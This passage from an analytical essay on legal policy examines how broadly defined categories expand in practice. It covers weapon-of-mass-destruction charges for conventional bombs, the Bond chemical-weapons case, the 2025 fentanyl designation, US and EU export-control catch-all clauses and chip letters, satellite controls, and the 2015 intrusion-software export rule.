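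| Boston Marathon, 2013 | 3 killed, more than 200 injured |
| Chelsea, Manhattan, 2016 | 31 injured |
| New York subway, 2017 | 3 with ringing ears and headaches |
| Pipe bombs posted to politicians and others, 2018 | None, because the bombs failed to detonate |

The Jerusalem bombing came under American law because six of the victims were American.

People can be charged over fake bombs because the offence includes attempts and conspiracies. Bruce Schneier's *IEDs Are Now Weapons of Mass Destruction* describes an earlier New York case in which men left mock devices outside a temple and a Jewish centre. Prosecutors charged them with conspiring to use weapons of mass destruction, although nothing they planted could have exploded. Conspiracy law normally works this way, since the men thought the bombs were real. Schneier exaggerates when he says that almost any weapon is a weapon of mass destruction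 under the law, which excludes knives and nearly all the guns that Americans own.

The zero in Kurzman's count partly reflects how the criminal code is organised. An archived Department of Justice manual page, *Use Of Biological, Nuclear, Chemical Or Other Weapons Of Mass Destruction*, lists separate statutes for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and describes section 2332a as covering "other" weapons of mass destruction. A prosecutor with a ricin case would often use the biological weapons statute, so the case might never enter a count of mass-destruction charges. The count is therefore good evidence of how prosecutors use this charge, but weaker evidence of how often Americans try to use germs or poison gas.

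Kurzman's essay also gives only one total for the whole decade and stops in 2019, so it can't show whether prosecutors have become more willing to bring the charge for small bombs. The simplest parallel with Levari's blue dots fails because prosecutors began with conventional explosives rather than graver weapons that later became rare. A subtler parallel might still hold if prosecutors lowered the standard from truck bombs that killed scores of people to a device that caused headaches. Testing that would take a list of every bombing they could have charged under section 2332a, including those they charged under ordinary explosives laws.

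### Why prosecutors like the charge

The usual complaint about the label "weapon of mass destruction" is that it is absurd. The Boston bombers built their devices from pressure cookers, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Boston bombs qualify as weapons of mass destruction* (2013) pointed out that the charge sounded odd to people who remembered the phrase from the search for Saddam Hussein's anthrax. The article added that the legal definition was broad enough to cover the grenades or pipe bombs that the brothers allegedly threw at police.

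Prosecutors have some basis for treating conventional bombs as weapons of mass destruction. The Justice Department's manual lists four examples of attacks with such weapons in the 1990s: the World Trade Center in 1993, Oklahoma City and the Tokyo subway in 1995, and American military housing in Saudi Arabia in 1996. All but the Tokyo attack used conventional explosives, and the Oklahoma City bomb killed 168 people, far more than the nerve gas did in Tokyo. If the law is meant to address mass killing, it would be strange for it to cover a weak chemical device but not a truck bomb.

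Drawing a line between large and small bombs is also hard. The harm a bomb does depends on where it is, who is nearby, and often whether the builder wired it correctly. The pipe bombs mailed in 2018 hurt nobody, but their maker deserves no credit for that. If prosecutors had to prove that a device could have killed 50 people, for example, they would need experts to argue about crowds and fragments, and a bomber might benefit from having built the device badly.

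Section 2332a also has practical advantages for prosecutors. It covers threats, attempts and conspiracies in one place, reaches attacks on Americans overseas, and allows a life sentence even if nobody is hurt. The ordinary federal offence of bombing commercial property carries at most 20 years in such a case. Prosecutors can make up some of that difference with other charges, including one with a long mandatory sentence for using a destructive device in a violent crime. The difference nearly disappears when somebody dies. In the Boston case, the government also charged the surviving bomber, Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, with destroying property by explosives resulting in death, which is punishable by death on its own.

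The remaining issue is the label "weapon of mass destruction". A critic of the charge told The World (2013) that there was some merit in recognising how victims feel about a novel or horrifying device. But he thought this had to be weighed against the public's reaction, because the Boston bomb was "not a weapon of mass destruction in an ordinary English sense". He seems right about the language. It is less clear that the broad definition harms defendants much, since a man who plants a bomb in a crowd can hardly claim he didn't know he was committing a serious crime. The breadth would be more troubling if it covered things people do innocently.

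Kurzman suggests two ways to make the law better match the term "weapons of mass destruction." Prosecutors could reserve the charge for plots that threaten many people. That would narrow the category in practice, but a new attorney general could immediately abandon the policy. Alternatively, Congress could rewrite the definition to cover everything capable of mass destruction, including high-capacity magazines, which would widen the category to objects in millions of homes.

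### A treaty that covers every toxic chemical

The breadth of section 2332a was arguably an accident, but the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, deliberately made their definition broad. They feared that a list of banned poisons would go out of date as soon as a chemist made a new one.

The definition starts with all toxic chemicals, meaning any chemical whose action on living processes can kill people or animals, incapacitate them temporarily or harm them permanently. Under the general-purpose criterion, these chemicals and the ingredients for making them count as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a purpose the convention permits and their type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

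A water company can hold tonnes of chlorine because it needs that much to treat water, but an army that drops barrels of chlorine on a town has used a chemical weapon. The quantity test gives inspectors something to check besides the owner's stated purpose. A laboratory might need a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but it could not justify a warehouse full.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has lists of chemicals, called schedules, that determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may look at, but they don't limit the ban. The Novichok nerve agent that attackers used against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 was a chemical weapon under the convention, even though that family of chemicals wasn't on the schedules. Governments decided in 2019 to add Novichok agents to the schedules, which brought them under routine declaration and inspection.

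The criterion keeps the ban from narrowing as technology changes, which neither a list of types nor a fixed threshold can do. But it also potentially covers almost anything poisonous, so whether the ban applies depends on somebody's judgement about purpose. That causes little trouble in a treaty, where the parties are governments and the subject is plainly warfare. Congress, however, copied the definition almost word for word into section 229, a criminal statute that applies to individuals.

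### The burned thumb

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her husband was the father of her close friend's unborn child. She took an arsenic-based chemical from her employer and ordered another chemical online. Over several months in 2006 and 2007, she went to the friend's house at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on the car door, the letterbox and the front door handle. The friend usually noticed the powder and avoided it. She burned her thumb once and rinsed it with water.

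Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon. They had a strong case under the wording of section 229, since the chemicals were toxic and revenge is not a peaceful purpose. Bond pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that the conviction could not stand. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, said that states, not the federal government, normally deal with local crime, and that he would not assume Congress meant to change this without a clear indication. He found none in the statute, which was written to carry out a treaty on chemical warfare. He also argued that nobody would naturally call what Bond did chemical warfare, and that the government's broad reading would make it a federal offence to poison goldfish.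 The government could still use the statute against terrorism, assassination and acts that might cause mass suffering.

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He thought the statute plainly covered Bond and that the majority had rewritten it to avoid the real question of whether Congress had the power to pass such a law. Hart and Fuller had a similar disagreement about whether a rule's purpose can limit its plain words. Scalia's reading of the words is more natural. Roberts's approach has the advantage of preserving the statute for the cases it was written for, but readers of section 229 now have to know about *Bond* to understand what it covers.

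The prosecution of Bond was also unusual. Roberts noted that the government could point to only a handful of cases under section 229, and most of them involved terrorist plots or substances that could have seriously harmed many people. Before *Bond*, the statute's broad wording had mostly not led to broad enforcement. When one prosecutor did use its full breadth, the case went to the Supreme Court twice and took about seven years to resolve.

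*Bond* doesn't help people accused under section 2332a of planting bombs. Congress named destructive devices, and section 921 names bombs, so a judge has much less room to find that Congress meant something else. A defendant in a chemical case under section 2332a would have a stronger argument, and the government may have been preparing for such a case when it turned to fentanyl.

### Fentanyl

On 15 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that designated illicit fentanyl and its main ingredients as weapons of mass destruction. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that hospitals also use as a painkiller. The order, *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (Federal Register, 2025), describes the drug as "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic" and gives two milligrams as a lethal dose. The head of the Drug Enforcement Administration welcomed the order and called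 the drug "a mass-casualty threat, not a routine narcotics case" in *Fentanyl Designated a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (DEA, 2025).

Trump was the first president to classify a narcotic as a weapon of mass destruction, according to Louis Jacobson (2025) of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Trump said that fentanyl killed up to 300,000 people a year, which Jacobson found exaggerated. Synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, killed about 72,800 Americans in 2023, which is still an enormous number and the best argument for the order.

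In *When Is a Drug a Weapon?* (2025), law students David Del Terzo and James Dunne examined whether the label fits the law. They found at least four federal definitions of a weapon of mass destruction, and the order doesn't specify which one it relies on.

| Law | What it covers | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Section 2332a, the criminal offence | Destructive devices, and chemical, biological and radiological weapons | None required |
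| Defense Against Weapons of Mass Destruction Act, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Weapons intended to kill or seriously injure, or capable of it | "A significant number of people", a phrase Congress left undefined |
| Law behind the Proliferation Security Initiative, a programme for stopping illegal shipments | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and their ingredients | None required |
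| Section 282 of Title 10, on military help in emergencies | Uses the term without defining it | Not stated |

An executive order can't amend any of these. The president can direct agencies' priorities and spending, but Congress decides what is a crime. If a prosecutor charged a fentanyl dealer under section 2332a, the jury would have to apply the statute's definition and could not treat the order as proof of anything. The order requires agencies to follow applicable law, and it doesn't mention section 2332a by number.

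The chemical clause in that section is the most likely to cover fentanyl, which is toxic. The clause has no minimum number of victims and covers ingredients as well as finished chemicals. But it applies only to a weapon "designed or intended to cause death or serious bodily injury", and Del Terzo and Dunne see several difficulties with applying that description to fentanyl. Companies developed fentanyl as a medicine, and dealers sell it as a drug. Dealers may be reckless about their customers' lives, but they don't profit from killing them. The clause also refers to the "release, dissemination, or impact" of chemicals, which seems to fit gas released in a subway better than pills that somebody chooses to buy.

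The statutes that require a significant number of victims raise a different problem. Tens of thousands of people die each year, but they die one at a time, in millions of separate sales. The government's best reply is that these laws ask what a weapon is capable of doing. At two milligrams a dose, a kilogram of fentanyl contains

1,000,000 mg ÷ 2 mg = 500,000 lethal doses.

On that reasoning, a large shipment could kill a significant number of people whatever its owner plans to do with it. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that exactly one dose reaches each of half a million people. The same reasoning would also classify the fentanyl in a well-stocked pharmacy warehouse as a weapon of mass destruction. The order avoids this by defining "illicit fentanyl" as fentanyl that somebody makes, sells or holds in violation of the drug laws. The category therefore depends on the owner's legal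 status, even though the chemical may be identical in the warehouse and in a dealer's car.

Fentanyl can be a weapon in the ordinary sense. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of a related drug into a Moscow theatre to subdue hostage-takers, and more than 110 hostages died. Anyone who did the same in an American theatre, intending to kill the audience, would be guilty under section 2332a, as they would have been before the order. The words "designed or intended" distinguish that attack from a street sale, much as the general-purpose criterion distinguishes a gas attack from a water company's use of chlorine.

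*Bond* would give a drug dealer some extra help, since a court could again ask what people ordinarily mean by a chemical weapon. But it would not settle the matter, because Roberts was mainly worried about the federal government taking over local crime, and drug trafficking has been a federal crime for generations.

No mass-destruction charge for selling fentanyl appears to have been reported in the year after the order, although a sealed or obscure case could exist. Prosecutors have continued to bring drug charges. DEA's *Three Defendants Charged with Fentanyl Trafficking* (2026), for example, reports that in September 2026 a grand jury in Minneapolis indicted three people for conspiracy and distribution. Prosecutors have little reason to change course, since federal drug law already allows very long sentences when a customer dies and doesn't require proof that the dealer wanted anyone dead.

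The order may have more effect outside the criminal courts. It tells the defence secretary and the attorney general to decide whether fentanyl justifies lending military resources to the Justice Department under section 282. The Posse Comitatus Act normally keeps the army out of law enforcement, but section 282 lets soldiers do some police work in an emergency involving a weapon of mass destruction, if this is necessary to protect life and civilian officers can't do it. Section 282 doesn't define "weapon of mass destruction", so officials have more room to interpret the term than under section 2332a. Del Terzo and Dunne think a court would probably borrow the criminal definition, because section 282 refers to it. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl ‘Weapon of Mass Destruction’* (2025) warned that the order could lead to more militarised policing and abusive military action. The fear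 had some basis, since the administration was already attacking boats near Venezuela that it accused of carrying drugs, as Axios' *Trump designates fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction* (2025) noted.

The government can already freeze traffickers' assets, but freezing doesn't transfer ownership. If a court accepted that selling fentanyl violated section 2332a, the sale would count as a federal crime of terrorism, and the government could also seek ownership of the traffickers' property. In a civil forfeiture case, it would only have to show that its claim was more likely true than not.

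The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to use intelligence about weapons of mass destruction to find smuggling networks. The department's office for countering such weapons had suggested something similar in a 2019 memo. In 2025, Representative Lauren Boebert introduced a bill to make the office treat fentanyl as a weapon of mass destruction, which suggests that at least one supporter of the idea thought it needed legislation. A defendant charged under section 2332a could make a judge decide whether the label was lawful, but it is hard to see who would bring a case when an office only assigns its analysts a new target, because no one has been charged.

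## Dual-use goods: licensing records and catch-all clauses

To treat fentanyl as a weapon of mass destruction, a prosecutor has to fit it into a definition that Congress wrote. The term "dual-use" puts no similar limit on export officials, because almost everything, from flour and lorries to laptops and lasers, has both civilian and military uses.

Most of the narrowing therefore comes from control lists. Brian Nilsson (2000) said in *"Catch All" Controls*, a speech he gave as a Commerce Department analyst, that more than 95 percent of American exports came under Commerce's rules but appeared on no control list. Such goods normally need no licence. Catch-all clauses are the main exception. Nilsson explained that they apply because of the buyer or the purpose, regardless of what the item can do.

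### From nuclear plants to data centres

The first American catch-all clauses, in the early 1980s, covered unlisted goods meant for nuclear weapons, reactors and fuel. Officials later learned that the same problem existed with other weapons, because Iraq had used low-level dual-use goods to make missiles and chemical and biological weapons. In September 1990, with American troops facing Iraq after its invasion of Kuwait, Milhollin (1990) told a House subcommittee in *Testimony* that US forces had never before had to confront the effects of arms proliferation in a developing country.

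That December the White House announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which extended the catch-all approach to missiles and to chemical and biological weapons. In the same statement, it promised exporters faster decisions and a "presumption of approval" for ordinary applications. The government was shortening its control lists as the Cold War ended, and the wider catch-all clauses were meant to cover some of the risk this created. Commerce processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999. For most exporters the controls had become much narrower, even though the catch-all clauses covered more.

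Later amendments took the clauses beyond weapons of mass destruction.

| Rules as of | End use covered | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Military | China |
| 2019 | Military | China, Russia and Venezuela |
| January 2021 | Military intelligence | China, Russia and several other countries |
| December 2024 | Military | Those three plus Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Nicaragua |
| November 2026 | Data centres that supply significant computing power to certain foreign companies | Anywhere |

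The 2012 entry comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2012). The bureau's military-intelligence rule (2021) also restricted what Americans could do to support such uses, so it covered work as well as goods.

"Military end use" is a broad term. It includes anything that "supports or contributes to" the operation, repair or production of a listed military item. A military end user can be an army, a national police force or any company whose work is intended to support such uses.

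The Bureau of Industry and Security called the 2026 data-centre control "a logical extension of existing controls". This fairly describes one step, since companies based in China already needed a licence to receive the chips and could get around this by renting them abroad. The bureau also argued that advanced AI could help someone design weapons of mass destruction, so the original purpose remained. But over four decades the clauses had widened from reactor parts to computing services for ordinary businesses. Officials made these changes in published amendments, so anyone can trace the widening, and few of the steps depended on reading old terms more broadly.

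### What an exporter has to know

Most catch-all clauses apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines knowledge to include awareness of a "high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. Nilsson's example of a warning sign was a small bakery ordering a high-performance computer.

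The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not" and judging exporters by what a reasonable person would have known. Under that test, a seller who thought there was a 55 percent chance of military use would clearly have needed a licence. The bureau did not adopt this wider definition, and the current one still uses "high probability".

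The knowledge test makes exporters investigate their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* is the main military catch-all. It has a public list of military buyers, but the list is expressly incomplete, and exporters must still check any company in the covered countries that isn't on it. A cautious firm may refuse a harmless customer because it can't rule out a military connection, which widens the control's effect without any decision by an official.

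### How an is-informed letter works

When Commerce first applied the clauses, exporters complained that they didn't know which buyers worried the government. Officials responded by creating the "informed" process, partly as a service to industry. In an is-informed letter, they told a company that a proposed sale posed an unacceptable risk.

The current military version gives officials much more power than that history suggests. The deputy assistant secretary for export administration can notify a company that specific exports need a licence because there is "an unacceptable risk" of military use or diversion. The notice can be oral, as long as a written one follows within two working days. The company must then get a licence or stop those exports, and violating this requirement is treated like violating any other licence rule.

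A letter can also cover goods that the general military clause does not. For China, the clause's knowledge test applies only to items listed in a special supplement to the regulation, while a letter can cover "any item". A company that receives a letter needs a licence whatever it believes about its customer, even if it has excellent evidence that the customer makes washing machines.

Officials don't have to publish the letter, and it binds only the company that receives it. A competitor can keep selling the same product until it gets its own letter or the government issues a general rule. A foreign company on the public list of military buyers can ask a committee from several departments to remove it from the list, but the same regulation gives letter recipients no such procedure.

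### Letters about chips

In the Bureau of Export Administration's 2001 rules, the nuclear catch-all clause let officials require a licence for "specified items to specified end-users". The military clause omits end users and refers only to specific exports. This wording made it easier to treat a whole country as the risk.

The US Commerce Department sent Nvidia a letter on 26 August 2022 restricting exports of some of its chips to China, Hong Kong and Russia. The stated reason was the risk of military use in China. According to ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* (2022), the letter covered the A100, the forthcoming H100 and any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both peak performance and link speed. Nvidia said it could lose up to $400 million in sales, and its rival AMD reported restrictions too, according to Fortune (2022). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler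 (2022) described such letters as rarely used.

The letters soon became more common, and their grounds changed:

- In April 2025 Commerce sent Nvidia the letter about the H20. Nvidia (2025) told investors that the stated risk was now use in "a supercomputer in China", with no mention of the military. The resulting charge was $4.5 billion, according to a later statement from Nvidia (2025).
- In May 2025 three makers of chip-design software received letters covering customers anywhere in China, on the ground of military risk.
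- In April 2026 letters stopped Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA from selling equipment to several plants of the Chinese chipmaker Hua Hong, according to FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026).

Two months later Commerce used a letter for a pair of AI models.

Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) called the software letters a novel use of the tool because they named China instead of particular companies. The 2022 letter to Nvidia had already done much the same, so the letters were novel more for the product they covered. Some of the software belonged to categories that normally needed no licence for China. Kirkland & Ellis also linked the letters to a dispute with China over rare earth minerals, and suggested that better relations might lead Commerce to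 withdraw them. Commerce did so at the start of July, after a trade agreement. It is hard to see why any military risk from the software would have been unacceptable in May but acceptable six weeks later.

Officials have a decent argument for acting by letter. A public proposal gives buyers months to stockpile, and a few companies may make almost all of a sensitive product, so a few letters can cover most of the supply. Reuters journalist Karen Freifeld reported that letters let the government bypass lengthy rule-writing, and that the restrictions in the 2022 letters later became rules. Those restrictions applied only by private letter for about six weeks. This is a reasonable use of an emergency power, but the regulation doesn't require officials to follow a letter with a rule.

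These letters are the clearest example of widening in the dual-use record. They began as part of controls on weapons proliferation and now restrict commercial chips. Officials decide case by case what risk is unacceptable, without needing prior agreement from a court or legislature.

### The European catch-all

Article 4 of the European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation also covers unlisted items and lets a national authority tell an exporter that it needs a licence. It applies to three kinds of use: weapons of mass destruction and their missiles, military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military goods.

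An exporter in the EU who is aware of such a use must tell the national authority, which decides whether to require a licence. An American exporter with the same knowledge must apply for a licence without being told to. EU member states may extend this duty to notify to exporters who have grounds for suspicion, so the threshold can differ between countries.

The embargo condition is probably the main limit on widening. The US government added countries to its military clause one amendment at a time, while a European licensing office generally can't apply its clause to another country until a separate political decision imposes an embargo. The limit isn't perfectly clear, because the EU's arms embargo on China rests on a 1989 political declaration, and whether that counts under Article 4 is debatable. The 2021 regulation also added a catch-all for surveillance technology that buyers might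 use for repression or serious human rights abuses.

European exporters still face much of the same uncertainty. Brockmann of SIPRI warns that some companies and researchers may not realise that catch-all clauses apply to their AI models or data, or even that they are exporters.

### What the licence figures show

American licensing has grown again since 1999. Commerce processed nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023, about three times the 1999 figure, and approved 85 percent of them, according to Transport Topics. The catch-all clauses don't account for all of the increase. GAO reports that the bureau attributed its growing workload to the transfer of firearms licensing to Commerce, controls on Russia, and closer scrutiny of exports to China.

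The part of the bureau that handles licensing had 217 funded positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024. Average processing time rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, according to official figures cited by the US-China Business Council (2026), a trade group. A long wait can lose an exporter the sale just as a refusal can, but a license granted too late is still counted as an approval.

The best figures on China cover companies on the Entity List. Commerce reviewed 3,934 applications involving them between 2018 and 2023, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Licensing Data, Says It Revoked 8 Huawei-Related Licenses This Year* (2024).

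| Outcome | Applications | Share of applications | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 2,641 | 67% | $335 billion | 38% |
| Denied, revoked or returned without action | 1,293 | 33% | $545 billion | 62% |

Two-thirds of applications succeeded, but they made up less than half of the total value because the unsuccessful applications were on average more than three times as large. People can therefore cite the same records as evidence that the controls are too weak or that they are strict.

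An application may come back without action because the exporter withdrew it, left out a document or turned out to qualify for an exception, so some of the 33 percent weren't refusals. The dollar values are for licences, not actual sales. In questions published by Michael McCaul (2023), then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, committee members noted that licence values for China seemed to far exceed recorded trade. They suspected that Commerce was counting each licence's value over its whole life.

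McCaul also cited a six-month period in 2020 and 2021 when Commerce denied less than 1 percent of applications to supply Huawei and SMIC, a large Chinese chipmaker. The wording of the SMIC restriction was part of the reason. Commerce applied its strictest policy to items "uniquely required" to make the most advanced chips, and McCaul wanted to replace this with "capable of producing" them. Most chipmaking tools can make both old and new chips, so hardly any are uniquely required for the new ones. The phrase narrowed a control that looked severe on paper and let sales continue to a company the government had publicly identified as a risk.

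### A mandate nobody could define

Congress gave Commerce an even vaguer instruction in 2018. The Export Control Reform Act required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and to control their export. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, complained that Congress had not defined either kind of technology or the word "essential".

That November, Commerce asked for comments on 14 fields, including biotechnology, robotics, quantum computing and AI. The AI entry alone covered neural networks, computer vision and speech processing. Read broadly, these categories could have led to controls on much of modern computing.

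For years, Commerce imposed few controls under the statute. In January 2020 it controlled a narrow class of software for training neural networks to analyse satellite images. Other controls covered items such as particular semiconductor materials and software for designing one type of transistor. In 2022 the bureau stopped labelling technologies as emerging or foundational, because it found the two hard to distinguish, and began labelling them by the statute's section number instead. In 2025 GAO still noted concern about how quickly the bureau could identify and control these technologies.

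Sam Weiss Evans, who had studied dual-use controls for over a decade, explained much of the difficulty in advance in *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce* (2019). Evans thought any definition of "emerging technology" would miss things that mattered, and offered a working definition of it as technology that could disrupt the status quo but that nobody had yet used successfully. That description is sensible, but a customs officer couldn't use it to classify a parcel.

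Evans also distinguished identifying a worrying capability from writing a control-list entry for it. Commerce acknowledged in its notice that officials had not yet evaluated the security effects of some of these technologies because they were new. The law still called on officials to write entries for them that exporters could follow.

International agreement added more delay. The law required the United States to propose its controls to the multilateral regimes, and Evans estimated that up to four years could pass between identifying a technology and getting other countries to control it. Wassenaar needed at least a year to change its lists, and the United States then took an average of eight and a half months to adopt the changes. Throughout that time, an American control could hurt American companies while foreign rivals kept selling. Evans therefore recommended formal definitions only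 for the few technologies that no other country would have during the whole period.

The phrase was also too vague to settle disputes. McCaul and Senator Marco Rubio wanted Commerce to consider deep ultraviolet lithography, a process for printing chips, for the foundational list. SEMI argued that most chipmaking equipment should stay off the list. Both sides could find support in the law because it didn't define its main terms. Commerce had also recently faced heavy criticism over a proposal on intrusion software, and its limited staff had other rules to write.

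The low output might partly reflect good judgement, since few young technologies are both essential to security and possible to contain. But procedure seems to be the main reason it differed so much from the letters. "Unacceptable risk" is as vague as "emerging technology", but an official can use it to restrict a product by signing a letter to one company. An "emerging technology" needed no licence until officials had worked out a technical description with other departments and published it as a rule. Vague words widened a control when officials could apply them directly, but produced very little when officials first had to define them precisely.

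Although its list of emerging technologies was short, Commerce still placed controls on AI by restricting AI chips, first through letters and then through its October 2022 rule. Meanwhile, its work on the 14 fields of emerging technology remained mostly unfinished.

### Satellites on the wrong list

Congress eventually set the export category for commercial satellites itself. By 1996, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton had moved communications satellites from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. Congress then learned that American companies had helped China investigate failed rocket launches, and feared that the advice would improve Chinese missiles. In 1998 it passed a law that returned commercial satellites and their parts to the munitions list from March 1999.

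Although the satellites themselves hadn't changed, munitions rules now applied to sales to close allies as well as to China, and a small American part could bring a European satellite under American control. The president also lost the power to return satellites to the Commerce Department's control without Congress. Congress restored that power in a law signed in January 2013, and in 2014 the government returned most commercial satellites and parts to Commerce. This was part of a wider effort to move less sensitive items off the munitions list, which the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the President's Reform Initiative* (2012) had described for Congress. A ban on satellite exports to China remained.

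James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington research centre, argues that the munitions controls backfired. He says that European companies used public subsidies to develop their own components, while American companies lost market share and smaller American suppliers left the business. Foreign manufacturers advertised satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no parts covered by the State Department's munitions rules. China kept developing its Long March rockets, and the United States lost the chance to have its experts inspect them before launches.

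The advertising is good evidence that some customers wanted to avoid American rules. Lewis's larger claim is harder to test, because his article gives no sales figures. Demand for communications satellites weakened at about the time the law took effect, and Iridium, a satellite telephone company, filed for bankruptcy in August 1999. European governments also had their own reasons to support a space industry. A falling American share of sales would fit his account, but it wouldn't show whether the controls or these other causes were responsible. Records of contracts in which buyers named licensing as their reason for choosing a rival would be more convincing.

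Defenders of the law can also reply that Congress wasn't trying to maximise sales. Lewis accepts that China used the American launches to improve its rockets. A law aimed only at launches in China might have dealt with that danger without covering sales to allies. Correcting the broader category took fifteen years, much longer than officials took to raise a computer limit, because it required an act of Congress.

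### Exports missing from the figures

Licence statistics count only applications, so they leave out firms that don't apply because they expect a refusal, can't afford a lawyer or would lose the customer while they waited. Suppose companies would like to make 100 sales, apply for licences for 40 and receive 34. The approval rate is 85 percent, but the control may have stopped up to 66 sales.

Letters are even harder to count. The public learned about the ones to Nvidia, AMD, Cadence and Synopsys largely because those companies had to tell investors about serious losses. Small private firms have no such duty. When McCaul asked Commerce for all the letters connected with its October 2022 chip controls, he received a first batch of 13 and then nothing more for at least seven weeks, so 13 is a minimum for that episode. He had also asked why some companies got letters or grace periods when others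 didn't.

A law passed in August 2025 requires Commerce to report to Congress each year on licence applications involving companies on the Entity List and the list of military buyers, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). That should improve the record for those companies. But a trade lawyer interviewed for Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025) thought it could make exporters more cautious about applying. If so, applications would fall even though the scope of the control had not changed.

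## Intrusion software: comments and surveys from the people regulated

Some of the people missing from licence records comment on proposed rules. In 2015 the Commerce Department received almost 300 comments on a proposed rule on hacking tools. Many commenters warned that the rule would hinder people who protect computers, and gave examples from their everyday work. But the commenters mostly wanted the rule changed, so their claims need checking against its text and officials' answers.

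### A control aimed at spyware

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, archives from the fallen governments showed that Western companies had sold them surveillance and censorship technology, according to *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (2015) by the computer scientist Collin Anderson and five advocacy groups. Britain and France proposed two export controls, which the Wassenaar states adopted in December 2013. One covered systems that monitor a whole country's internet traffic. The other concerned "intrusion software", such as the programs FinFisher and the Italian company Hacking Team sold to governments for secretly taking over phones and computers. Documents leaked in 2015 showed that Hacking Team's customers included Bahrain, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Sudan.

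A program must meet both parts of the definition. First, it must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus software, or to defeat a computer's protections against unsafe code. Second, it must extract or change data, or alter the "standard execution path" of another program so that the other program runs instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, copy-protection software and programs that owners install to find lost devices.

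This definition covers software based on what it can do and sets no minimum level of severity. It also applies whether or not the computer's owner has agreed to the intrusion, and that consent is the main difference between a spy and a security tester.

The entry covered equipment and software specially designed for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and "technology" for developing intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. In *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, Anderson applied these distinctions to FinFisher's catalogue.

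| Product | What it did | Status in Anderson's reading |
|---|---|---|
| FinSpy | Ran secretly on the target's device | Intrusion software, so not controlled |
| FinSpy Master | Collected data from infected devices | Controlled |
| FinFly Web | Created fake websites that installed FinSpy | Controlled |
| FinFly ISP | Slipped FinSpy into files as people downloaded them | Controlled |

There were good reasons to control everything except the spyware itself. If the spyware had been controlled too, a victim who took an infected phone abroad could have been exporting a controlled item, and antivirus companies might have needed licences to exchange samples of malicious code.

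### How a bug report could need a licence

*Export controls and the implications for security research tools* reports that officials who helped draft the entry told Privacy International they had never meant it to cover legitimate research tools. The group was still worried about the control on technology. For example, suppose an American researcher finds a flaw in power-station software made by a German company.

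1. She writes an exploit, a short program that takes advantage of the flaw. Hers gets past the computer's protections and opens the calculator, which harmlessly proves that an attacker could run other programs too.
2. The exploit defeats a protection and makes the software run outside instructions, so it meets the definition of intrusion software. She can still send it freely, because the entry doesn't control intrusion software itself.
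3. The company also needs to know why the exploit works and how an attacker could write others like it. Otherwise it may block her example without fixing the cause. Her explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software.
4. Emailing the explanation to Germany is an export. Showing it to a German colleague in her own laboratory is a deemed export.
5. Published information is exempt, but power stations may take years to install a fix, so neither she nor the company wants to publish. She may therefore need a licence.

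On this reading, a researcher could publish an explanation of the attack without a licence but might need one to explain it privately to the company that could stop it.

### The American proposal and the response

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its version on 20 May 2015 in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, published in the Federal Register. Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada. The bureau said the entry covered some penetration-testing products, which security staff use to find weaknesses by attacking their own networks, and that the technology control covered "proprietary research" on vulnerabilities. It also planned to refuse most applications for products with "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities", but the proposal defined neither term. A rootkit hides inside a computer's operating system,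 and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that defenders don't yet know about.

The bureau promised broad licences for some customers and admitted that it didn't know what effect the rule would have. It later reported receiving "almost 300" comments, although the online docket shows 264. Some of the others may have come by email or post, which the bureau also accepted. Its later summaries group the comments by complaint and don't count them by type of author. The known critics included academics, rights groups and Google, and security companies such as FireEye and Synack formed a coalition against the proposal, according to Ruohonen and Kimppa's *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019).

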